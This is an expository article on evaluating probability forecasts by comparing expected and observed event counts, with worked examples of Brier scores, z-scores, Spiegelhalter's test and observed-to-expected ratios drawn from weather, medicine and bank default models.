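# Checking probability forecasts by comparing predicted and observed event counts

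## Probability forecasts, calibration and event counts

A probability forecast, made before anyone knows the outcome, gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. For example, a weather service puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.3, a bank puts the chance that a borrower will stop paying within the year at 0.02, and a geologist gives a planned well a 0.25 chance of finding oil. People act on such forecasts, so they need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. One way is a count check, which, for a group of forecasts, compares the number of events that happened with the number expected, allowing for chance. The expected number is the sum of the forecast probabilities.

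Checking a probability forecast takes a group of outcomes because a single outcome carries almost no information about the forecast. Suppose the forecast for rain is 0.8 and the day stays dry. Dry weather had one chance in five, which is common enough. Rain would not have confirmed the 0.8 either, since it fits 0.6 or 0.95 about as well. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing medical risk models on new patients, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can observe an individual's event probability, only whether the event occurred. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), doubted that the "true" probability of rain on a given day has any practical meaning.

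A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast is exactly 0 or 1. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of dry weather on every even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but Kadane expected them to last only a few days.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated if, among all cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out to be events. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Discrimination, a separate quality, is how well the forecasts separate cases that become events from those that do not, whatever the level of the probabilities.

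A forecaster can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. Anna forecasts 0.3 every day. She is calibrated, since it rains on 30% of the days to which she gave 0.3, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. (Dawid used the same case to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts good.) Bruno forecasts 0.6 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.5 on each of the 70 dry days. His discrimination is perfect, so a listener who knew his habits could tell which days would be wet. But his forecasts are badly calibrated, since it rained on all of his 0.6 days and none of his 0.5 days. Anyone who used them as probabilities would expect rain on more than half the days, when it rained on only 30%.

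### Three measures built case by case

Forecasters and modellers usually summarise performance in a single score. Three such scores are common, and five days of rain forecasts are enough to compute them all.

| Day | Forecast of rain | Outcome | Squared difference | Negative log of the probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | rain | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Tuesday | 0.8 | rain | 0.04 | 0.223 |
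| Wednesday | 0.6 | dry | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| Thursday | 0.4 | rain | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| Friday | 0.1 | dry | 0.01 | 0.105 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The five squared differences add up to 0.78, so the score is 0.78 / 5 = 0.156. A forecaster who said 0.5 every day would score 0.25.

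The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not encourage forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. The original formula adds the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the score used here. Brier's example of ten forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the scale used here. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the scale used here.

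Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On Wednesday the forecast of rain was 0.6 and the day stayed dry, so the relevant probability is 0.4. The last column adds up to about 2.27, which makes the log loss 0.453. Lower is again better, and a forecast of 0.5 every day would give 0.693. The two scores differ most when a forecast is certain and wrong. If an event happens after a forecast of 0, it adds 1 to the sum of squared differences, the most any one case can add, but it makes the log loss infinite.

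Both scores are strictly proper, which means that the correct probabilities have a better expected score than any others. A forecaster therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is named after a graph that gives the same number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. The table has three wet days and two dry ones, which make six wet-dry pairs. The wet day had the higher forecast in every pair except Thursday and Wednesday, since Thursday was wet with a forecast of 0.4 and Wednesday was dry with a forecast of 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none. Bruno would get 1, and Anna would get 0.5 because her forecasts are all ties.

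The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

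Unlike the AUC, the Brier score and log loss depend on the level of the probabilities. But all three are averages over individual cases or pairs of cases, and a modest error in the same direction in every case can be hard to detect in such an average.

### The portfolio and its two counts

A portfolio is any group of forecasts judged together, whether or not money is invested in them. Its expected count is the sum of the forecast probabilities, and its observed count is the number of events that happened. The sum gives the expected count because each case adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of p.

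For the five days, the expected count is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.8, and the observed count is 3. (An expected count need not be a whole number.) Halving every forecast leaves the AUC at 0.83 but lowers the expected count to 1.4, against the same three wet days. The match is worse, as it should be, but with only five cases the difference could still be luck.

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) starts from a hundred independent forecasts of 80%. The expected count is 80 events, but the observed count varies by chance, so the test is whether the gap between them is larger than chance would readily produce. A count of 78 is unremarkable, but a count of 50 would be next to impossible if the forecasts were right, even though none of the 50 times the event didn't happen would prove anything alone.

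The expected count is the sum of the forecasts, so the forecasts do not have to be equal. Fifty forecasts of 0.9 and fifty of 0.7 also give an expected count of 80. This is useful in practice because calibration is defined over all cases with the same probability, and there may be no two such cases. Statistical models typically produce a different value for every case, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) observe in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*.

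Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian tumour model on 894 women whose data had not been used to build it. Its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked the women by risk very well. Its probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers, but surgeons found 434, which is 23% more. The model therefore underestimated risk on average, an error that the AUC does not measure.

Agreement between the predicted and observed counts is weaker evidence of good calibration than disagreement is of poor calibration. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients, and the observed count came within about 1% of the expected count. Yet the model's probabilities were too high for patients with forecasts above 0.2. Most patients had lower forecasts, where the fit was mostly good, so the error barely affected the total. Total counts can therefore match even when the counts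 for high-risk patients alone would not.

Brier's 1950 paper, which introduced the Brier score, also groups 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands and compares each band with how often it rained. In the top band, 0.80 to 1.00, it rained on only half the occasions. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

### Where the comparison is routine

Several professions routinely make this comparison, mostly under their own names for it. In banking, the forecast is the probability of default (PD), which is the lender's estimate of the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within a set period, usually a year. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international standards for bank supervision, requires banks that use their own PDs to compare them regularly with the actual default rate in each grade of borrower, and to update the analysis at least once a year. If defaults remain higher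 than expected, the bank must raise its estimates. In medicine, Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of observed to expected events in every test of a clinical risk model.

Life insurers divide actual deaths, lapsed policies and disability claims by the expected figures and call the result the actual-to-expected (A/E) ratio, as LIMRA's *Experience Studies Enter a New Era for Life Insurance* (2025) explains. The Society of Actuaries' *2019 Individual Life Insurance Mortality Experience Report* (2024) calculates this ratio for deaths from 2012 to 2019, using a standard mortality table for the expected deaths. Oil companies make a similar comparison for wells. Rudolph and Goulding, in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results* (2017), compared the chances of success that ExxonMobil's staff assigned before drilling with the results from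 1994 to 2015.

### The frequency reading of calibration

These comparisons rest on a frequency reading of calibration, in which a forecaster's probabilities should match how often the events occur. Dawid made this precise in a 1982 paper. A forecaster issues one forecast a day and learns each outcome before issuing the next. Someone else picks a test set of days in any way, provided they decide whether to include each day before its outcome is known. Dawid proved that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, p − π tends to zero with probability one as the set grows without limit, where p is the share of days in the set on which the event occurred and π is the average forecast on those days.

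Multiplying p and π by the number of days gives the observed and expected counts. The theorem therefore implies that if the forecaster's probabilities are right, the difference between the counts, divided by the number of forecasts, must approach zero.

The tester must select each day before seeing its outcome, since otherwise they could pick only dry days and make any forecaster look wrong. They may select all days with a forecast near 0.3, as in the ordinary definition of calibration, or use information the forecaster ignored. Dawid considers a forecaster whose probability of rain is, in effect, the share of wet days so far. These forecasts are calibrated over all days, but in a climate where wet days cluster, it will rain more often than forecast on days that follow a wet day.

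Dawid's result also relies on daily feedback. It holds even though one day's weather depends on the last, because each forecast can take account of everything that has already happened. A bank that rates all its borrowers in January has no such feedback during the year. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent always expects to be calibrated when earlier outcomes are known. Without that knowledge, the forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

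The theorem describes what forecasters must believe about their own calibration if their beliefs obey the laws of probability. It does not guarantee that real forecasters are calibrated, and Dawid thought good calibration was rare in practice. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting rule fails on some possible sequence of weather. The theorem still gives testers a standard that forecasters have already accepted, because the forecasters' own probabilities rule out a lasting gap between the predicted and observed counts.

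Critics objected to the reliance on the long run. Lad, in *The calibration question* (1984), called limiting frequencies irrelevant to the evaluation of the probability of any event, and proposed to treat calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. He is right about single forecasts, but a count check does not grade single forecasts. Kadane's objection is a bigger problem for anyone with real data. A limit places no constraint on any finite stretch of outcomes, so it does not determine how many bad days should persuade a forecaster that something is wrong. Dawid gave no exact answer, but he offered a working rule. The forecaster chooses in advance an event to which the forecasts give a probability near zero, such as a very large gap between predicted and observed counts over a long record, and doubts the forecasts if it happens. Dawid noted that this is close to ordinary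 hypothesis testing.

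## Why a total can show an error that average scores hide

Small forecast errors in the same direction add up across cases, while chance variation partly cancels, so the gap between expected and observed counts can reveal errors that barely change an average score.

Suppose a portfolio holds n independent cases, every forecast equals p, and the true probability is p + d. Each case then adds d, on average, to the difference between the observed and expected counts, so the total difference averages n × d. If the forecast is right, each outcome has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent outcomes add, so chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). With four times as many cases, the average total difference is four times as large, but the standard deviation only doubles.

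The z-score is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation the count would have if the forecasts were right. In a large portfolio, correct forecasts produce a z-score above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. An error of d in each of n forecasts with probability near p produces a z-score of about d√n / √(p(1 − p)), so an error too small to detect in 100 cases can be obvious in 10,000.

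For the Brier score, let q be the true probability. A forecast of p then scores (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which gives an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Even a perfect forecast has an average score of q(1 − q), because the outcome is uncertain. An error in the forecast adds only (p − q)², or d², so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 and an error of 0.02 adds 0.0004. More cases do not increase this amount, because the score is an average. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) derives the same result and concludes that a slightly wrong prediction adds almost nothing to the score.

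Log loss has the same weakness. The expected value of any smooth, strictly proper score is lowest at the true probability, and near that point it rises roughly with the square of the forecast error. For log loss, a small error d raises the expected score by about d² / (2q(1 − q)), which is more than d² but still shrinks quickly as d gets smaller.

### A worked example: 2,000 forecasts of 5%

Imagine a lender who gives each of 2,000 borrowers a probability of default (PD) of 5%, when the true probability is 7%. The borrowers default independently. The lender's forecasts give an expected count of 100 defaults, but about 140 borrowers will default. Suppose exactly 140 do.

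If the forecasts were right, the count would have a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 9.75. The z-score is therefore 40 / 9.75, or about 4.1. Fewer than one in 10,000 such portfolios would have 140 or more defaults if the forecasts were right.

With a forecast of 5% for every borrower, each of the 140 defaults adds 0.95² = 0.9025 to the Brier total and each of the other 1,860 borrowers adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The total is 131, so the average score is 131/2,000 = 0.0655. Forecasts of 7%, the observed default rate, would have scored 0.0651. Defaults were 40% above the forecast, but the score is only 0.0004, or 0.6%, worse. Chance variation between sets of 2,000 borrowers gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.005, roughly 13 times that difference.

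A fairer approach is to score both sets of forecasts on the same borrowers and test the difference, which removes much of the chance variation. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, give a general formula for the standard error of such a paired difference. Here the 5% forecast scores 0.0376 worse than the 7% forecast for each borrower who defaults, and 0.0024 better for each one who does not. The average difference is 0.0004, with a standard error of 0.00023, so z is about 1.75. By the usual threshold of 2, the lender could not conclude that the 5% forecasts were worse than perfect ones. With log loss, the 5% and 7% forecasts score 0.2574 and 0.2536, and the paired comparison gives a z of about 1.84, which is also below the threshold.

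The paired comparison is weaker because it measures how far the 140 observed defaults are from 120, while the count check measures how far they are from 100. The average difference between the two Brier scores equals 0.04 × (observed default rate − 0.06), so the two sets of forecasts tie if 6% of the borrowers, or 120, default. A lender who wants to know whether the 5% forecasts are right should compare the observed defaults with 100, the number those forecasts predict.

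The next table shows how many borrowers each method needs to reach a z-score of 2 on average, with the same 5% forecasts and 7% true rate.

| Method | Borrowers needed |
|---|---|
| Count check | 475 |
| Paired comparison of Brier scores with perfect forecasts | about 2,600 |
| Comparison of the Brier score with the value 0.0651 | about 1.3 million |

A tester can do this calculation before seeing any outcomes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends doing so for any new score, to check whether the expected amount of data could be enough to distinguish two forecasts. Its examples include events with a probability of one in a thousand, so thousands of cases contain only a handful of events.

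Hoessly's simulations show the same contrast with forecasts that differ between patients. One set used a model of osteoporosis to generate outcomes for 1,000 patients in each of 5,000 runs. When the forecasts were right, the expected count minus the observed count lay between −15 and 14 in 95% of the runs. Adding 0.1 to every forecast moved this range to between 85 and 115, but the corresponding ranges for the Brier score overlapped, at 0.045 to 0.065 and 0.057 to 0.073.

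The overlap makes the Brier score look weaker than it is. With an error of 0.1, a paired comparison against the correct forecasts would have given a z-score of nearly 7, but the correct forecasts are known only in a simulation.

### The AUC does not depend on the level

Since the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, doubling every probability cannot change it: the higher of two forecasts remains the higher, and ties remain ties. (Doubling makes sense only if no forecast is above 0.5.)

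Suppose a lender gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 2% and another 1,000 a PD of 8%. Both forecasts are right, and 20 borrowers in the first group and 80 in the second default. The AUC is 0.66. If the lender had doubled both forecasts to 4% and 16%, the AUC would still be 0.66, but the expected count would be 200, twice the 100 defaults that occurred. In the earlier example, where all 2,000 forecasts are equal, the AUC is 0.5 whatever their value.

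The Brier score can change even when the order of the forecasts does not. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, simulated a million cases with a perfectly calibrated model, then raised every forecast of 0.3 or more and lowered the rest, keeping all the forecasts in the same order. The AUC stayed at 0.831, but the Brier score rose from about 0.157 to 0.178.

### Giving the Brier score a reference value

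A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends heavily on how predictable the events are. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts of who smokes had a median score of 0.168. The osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median of 0.064, which looks much better only because osteoporosis was rarer.

If a forecast of p is right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so the lender's forecasts of 5% should have scored 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. They actually scored 0.0655, which is 38% higher. This comparison would show the lender a serious problem, which the lender might miss by comparing 0.0655 only with 0.0651, the score that forecasts of the right probability would have received.

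David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, built a test on this comparison. Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, was concerned with forecasts for medical patients, but the algebra applies to any forecast of a yes-or-no outcome. Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then y² = y, and so

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = y − 2py − p + 2p² = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

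Averaging over all cases shows that the Brier score minus its own expected value equals the average of (y − p)(1 − 2p). If the forecasts are right, y − p averages zero in the long run, and so does the whole expression. Dividing its sum by the standard deviation gives Spiegelhalter's z:

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)).

If all the forecasts are equal, 1 − 2p is the same for every case and cancels, apart from its sign. This leaves Σ(y − p) in the numerator, which is the observed count minus the expected count. Spiegelhalter's test and the count check then contain the same information. In the lender's portfolio, the Brier score is 0.0180 above its expected value, with a standard deviation of 0.0044, and the z-score is again 4.1. The Brier score therefore did contain evidence of an error, but detecting it required comparing the score with its expected value.

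When the forecasts differ, the factor 1 − 2p acts as a weight. It is 0.9 for a forecast of 5%, 0.4 for 30% and zero for 50%. A 50% forecast contributes nothing because its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a forecaster gives 50% on 2,000 occasions and the event happens on 1,300 of them, the Brier score is exactly 0.25, as expected, but a count check gives a z-score of 13.4.

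The weight is negative above 50%, so extra events raise the Brier score if their forecasts were below 50% but reduce it if their forecasts were above 50%. These effects can cancel if the forecasts are too low across the whole range. The manual for the *brier* command in Stata, a statistics package, has an example with a pundit's forecasts for 20 basketball games. The forecasts averaged 0.4785, for an expected count of 9.6 wins, but the team won 13. Spiegelhalter's z is −0.63, so the Brier score was slightly better than expected. The mean and spread of the forecasts imply a z-score of about 1.7 for the count. Twenty games are too few to judge the pundit, but the count suggests the forecasts were too low.

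Both tests are special cases of a more general one, which Lai and colleagues credit to Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid (1993). The tester chooses a weight w for each case before learning its outcome, then calculates Σw(y − p) / √(Σw²p(1 − p)). If the forecasts are right, the result approximately follows the standard normal distribution in a large sample. Setting every weight to 1 gives the count check, and setting w = 1 − 2p gives Spiegelhalter's test. A tester can also check the count in one group, such as the cases with the highest forecasts, by giving those cases a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

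The best weights depend on the error. The count check, which uses equal weights, is the most sensitive choice if the forecasts misstate the odds of every event by the same small percentage. Spiegelhalter's weights suit forecasts that are too extreme, with too many events among the low forecasts and too few among the high ones. These two errors would offset each other in a count.

Lai and colleagues object to Spiegelhalter's null hypothesis, under which every forecast equals the true probability. No real forecaster is perfect, so a test on a large enough sample will almost always reject this hypothesis, and rejecting it reveals little about how good the forecasts are. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, makes the same point about calibration tests in general. It also applies to the count check. With two million mortgages and a forecast of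 5%, an error of 0.05 percentage points would give a z-score above 3. The size of the gap therefore matters as much as the z-score. A lender can usually ignore an error of 0.05 percentage points, but not 140 defaults when 100 were expected.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) also criticize Spiegelhalter's test in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*. They simulated data from correct and incorrect models, with 10,000 repetitions per scenario. The test should have rejected about 5% of the correct models, but it rejected almost none, and it also missed real errors. They advise against relying on it alone.

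However, they tested each model on the same data they had used to fit it. Fitting a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, normally makes its probabilities add up to exactly the observed count. A count check would therefore have given a z-score of zero for every model, even a wrong one. The fit also removes much of the variation that Spiegelhalter's test depends on. Their result is a good reason to run either test out-of-sample, meaning on cases that played no part in building or adjusting the forecasts, but it is weak evidence against Spiegelhalter's test when the test is run that way.

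### Splitting the score into components

Defenders of scores have another reply, which is to split the average into parts and look at calibration separately. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, write

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To find the three components, the tester scores two more sets of forecasts on the same cases. The first set uses the overall share of events as the forecast for every case. Its score is the uncertainty component, which is the same for every forecaster. The second set is a recalibrated version of the original forecasts. The tester sorts the cases by forecast, groups neighbouring cases, and replaces each forecast with the share of events in its group. An algorithm chooses the groups, merging adjacent ones whenever the share of events would otherwise fall as the forecasts rise.

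Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, so it measures how much better the forecasts could do than a constant if their levels were right. A good forecaster has low miscalibration and high discrimination. The method works for any proper score, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that an older split into calibration and refinement does too.

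In the lender's portfolio, recalibration replaces every 5% with 7%. Miscalibration is 0.0655 − 0.0651 = 0.0004, discrimination is zero and uncertainty is 0.0651. The miscalibration looks negligible until it is compared with what chance would produce. If the 5% forecasts had been right, chance alone would have produced an average miscalibration of 0.0475 / 2,000, or about 0.000024. The actual value is about 17 times as large, which is the square of the count's z-score of 4.1. So the score again gives the same evidence as the count, provided that the tester allows for chance.

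Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the method to forecasts of solar flares, eruptions on the Sun that can disrupt communications. Each forecaster gave the probability that a flare of class C1.0 (moderately small) or stronger would occur the next day. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the forecasts on the same 577 days in 2016 and 2017, and such flares occurred on 30.3% of those days. The uncertainty component of the Brier score is 0.211, which is the score a constant forecast of 30.3% would have received.

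| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The US agency did best on every measure. The average score hides a difference between the last two rows. Trinity College's forecasts had a worse Brier score than the Korean ones because they were poorly calibrated, but they were better at separating days with flares from days without. If every forecast had been wrong by the same amount, their miscalibration of 0.034 would correspond to an error of about 18 percentage points, since the square root of 0.034 is about 0.18. After recalibration, Trinity College would have scored about 0.16 and the Korean agency about 0.18. Someone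 who can adjust the probabilities before using them might therefore prefer Trinity College's forecasts. These recalibrated scores are somewhat optimistic, because they use the same outcomes for the adjustment and the test.

Good discrimination and poor calibration can also offset each other completely. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined the average probability that surveyed professional economists gave to US output shrinking, for 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006. For forecasts made four quarters ahead, the Brier score was 0.177, the same as for a constant forecast, and the miscalibration and discrimination components were both 0.018. With only 61 quarters, recalibration can fit chance patterns and raise both components together, so these scores don't establish that the economists had useful information but expressed it at the wrong level. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*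 (2013) deals with this uncertainty by treating the components as estimates with their own sampling errors.

The split also reveals differences in discrimination, which a total cannot show. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two perfectly calibrated rain forecasters whose expected counts both match the number of wet days. The first is certain and right every day, which gives a Brier score of 0, while the second always forecasts 0.5 and scores 1/4.

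In two of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecast was wrong by 0.1. The forecasts were all too high in the first simulation and too high or too low at random in the second, but the median Brier score was 0.176 in both. Only in the second did the expected and observed counts agree on average. Its forecasts were also calibrated, except near 0 and 1, because the cases with a forecast of 0.6, for example, were an even mix of cases with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The errors raised the Brier score by 0.01 in both simulations, through poor calibration in the first and mostly through weaker discrimination in the second.

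The miscalibration component increases with errors in either direction, so it does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The gap between the predicted and observed counts shows the direction in units a lender can use directly, such as 40 more defaults than expected. However, errors in opposite directions both add to miscalibration, while a count check can miss them unless the tester also compares the counts within groups.

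## Computing the expected count and its margin of error

A count check has six steps. The tester should finish the first two before anyone knows an outcome.

1. Freeze the forecasts by listing every case in the portfolio and saving its probability.
2. Fix the time horizon and the definition of the event.
3. Add the probabilities to get the expected count.
4. When the period ends, count the events.
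5. Work out p(1 − p) for each forecast and add the results. The sum is the variance of the count, and its square root is the standard deviation.
6. Divide the observed minus the expected count by the standard deviation to get the z-score, or calculate an exact p-value, which is the chance of a count at least this far from the expected one if the forecasts are right.

If the tester doesn't record the forecasts before the period starts, later information can leak into them. Suppose a lender compares this year's defaults with probabilities updated in December. By then the lender has raised the probabilities for borrowers who missed payments in the autumn, so the forecasts will look more accurate than they were. The time horizon and the definition of default must also match those used in the forecasts. One-year default probabilities will look too high if the tester stops counting after nine months,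 or counts only bankruptcies when the forecasts covered any payment more than 90 days late.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has rules for these choices. Its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) tell banks to use the probabilities of default (PDs) that applied at the start of the period. Banks leave out customers whose ratings were already more than 12 months old, but they must report the average PD and the number of defaults among them so that a supervisor can see whether the exclusion improved the result. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require these banks to submit validation results for all their approved internal credit risk models.

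The variance in step 5 is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that one event doesn't make another more or less likely. All the calculations that follow assume independence. Events that tend to happen together need a wider margin of error.

### The distribution of the count

The count follows the binomial distribution if all the forecasts are equal and the Poisson-binomial distribution if they differ. In *The Poisson binomial distribution*, Tang and Tang (2019) trace the latter to the mathematician Poisson.

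| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Expected count | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation is √6.3, or 2.5. A tester might be tempted to use the average forecast, 47.5%, for all forty cases. The expected count would still be 19, but the variance would be 40 × 0.475 × 0.525 = 9.98 and the standard deviation 3.2, which is too large. Forecasts of 10% and 90% leave less to chance than a forecast of 47.5%. In general, with p̄ as the average forecast,

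Σp(1 − p) = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p − p̄)².

The last term measures how much the forecasts differ from one another, and the shortcut ignores it.

Suppose 25 events happen. If the forecasts are right, the exact chance of 25 or more is 1.4%, but the shortcut gives about 4%. Doubling these figures to allow for forecasts that are too high or too low gives 2.8% and about 8%, so only the exact calculation gives a significant result at the usual 5% level. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, for a given expected count, the binomial is the most spread-out of these distributions, so the shortcut tends to hide forecast errors.

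The shortcut causes little error when all the probabilities are low. If a bank gives 500 borrowers a PD of 1% and another 500 a PD of 5%, the standard deviation is 5.36, and using 3% for everyone gives 5.39.

A short program can calculate the exact distribution by adding one case at a time. With no cases, the count is 0 with probability 1. After the program adds a case with forecast p, the probability of k events is

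(1 − p) × (old probability of k events) + p × (old probability of k − 1 events).

After the last case, the tester adds up the probabilities of all counts at least as extreme as the observed one. For very large portfolios, Tang and Tang also describe a faster method that uses a Fourier transform.

### Normal and Poisson approximations

The z-score relies on the normal approximation, which improves as the standard deviation grows. Tang and Tang quote a guarantee that the error in any cumulative probability is at most 0.79 divided by the standard deviation. For the forty forecasts, this worst-case limit is 0.31, which is too large to be useful, but the actual error is much smaller. The z-score for 25 events is 6 / 2.51 = 2.39, which gives a one-sided chance of 0.8%, compared with the exact value of 1.4%. Because counts are whole numbers, testers often reduce the gap between the observed and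 expected counts by half an event before computing z. This lowers z to 2.19 and gives a chance of 1.4%, which matches the exact value.

The normal approximation is poor when the expected count is small. Suppose a lender expects two defaults among 200 loans with a PD of 1% each, but six default. The z-score is 2.84, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.2%, but the exact chance of six or more defaults is 1.6%. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives 1.7%.

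The Poisson distribution needs only the expected count, which is also its variance. According to Tang and Tang, it fits well if the sum of the squared probabilities is far below the sum of the probabilities. For the 200 loans, these sums are 0.02 and 2. For the forty forecasts, they are 12.7 and 19, and the Poisson standard deviation would be 4.4 instead of 2.5. The exact calculation is quick on a computer, so a tester who is unsure which approximation applies can use it instead.

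### The observed-to-expected ratio

A z-score measures how surprising a gap is, but not how large it is. To measure its size, testers divide the observed count by the expected count, which gives the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio. The lender who expected 100 defaults among 2,000 borrowers and saw 140 has an O/E ratio of 1.4.

The margin of error is easiest to calculate for the natural logarithm of the ratio. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives the logarithm's standard error as √((1 − φ) / (Nφ)), where N is the number of cases and φ is the proportion that become events. Since Nφ is the number of events, the lender's standard error is √(0.93 / 140), or 0.082. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.177 and 0.496. Converted back to ratios,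 the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.19 to 1.64. The true default rate could plausibly be 19% to 64% above the forecast.

When events are rare, the ratio's standard error is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. A lender with 100 defaults therefore knows the ratio to within about 20%, or two standard errors, however many borrowers there were.

This interval treats the forecasts as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, also consider the uncertainty that comes from developing a model on limited data. They built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717 others. The model predicted about 125 deaths and 95 occurred, giving a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.76, with an interval of 0.63–0.92. When they also allowed for the different models that another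 development sample might have produced, the interval widened to 0.56–1.02, which includes 1.

A hospital that wants to know whether this model's forecasts are too high should use the narrower interval, which shows that they are. The wider interval is for judging whether the same method would overestimate risk again if the developers rebuilt the model.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test can detect forecasts that are too high or too low, while a one-sided test can detect only one of these errors. At the 5% level, a two-sided test rejects the forecasts if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A one-sided test for forecasts that are too low rejects them if the z-score is above 1.645. The tester must choose the direction before seeing the count, because choosing it to match the count raises the chance of rejecting correct forecasts from 5% to 10%.

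Bank supervisors usually test for PDs that are too low, because those leave a bank with too little capital. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the PDs are right, since badly wrong forecasts can pass when the portfolio is small. Tasche (2020), in *Proving prediction prudence*, therefore proposes also testing the opposite hypothesis, that the PDs are equal to or below the true probabilities. A bank that can reject that hypothesis has positive evidence that its forecasts are cautious.

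Tasche also recommends repeating the test with each loan weighted by its size. A count gives every borrower the same weight, so it can miss a problem concentrated in a few large loans. In a simulated portfolio of 100 borrowers, the three largest loans made up 20% of the money lent. The default rate was 1.9 percentage points above the average PD, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). When weighted by loan size, the gap was 6.6 points, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.07 depending on the method.

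### The binomial and Jeffreys tests for bank default models

Banks usually sort borrowers into rating grades and give everyone in a grade the same probability of default (PD), so the number of defaults in each grade is binomial if defaults are independent. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) describes a one-sided binomial test, which rejects the PD if defaults reach a critical number. This is the smallest number for which the chance of seeing that many defaults or more would be, say, 1% or less if the PD were right. For 100 borrowers with a PD of 1%, the critical number is 5. The normal approximation gives 4, which is too low because 4 or more defaults would occur 1.8% of the time if the PD were right.

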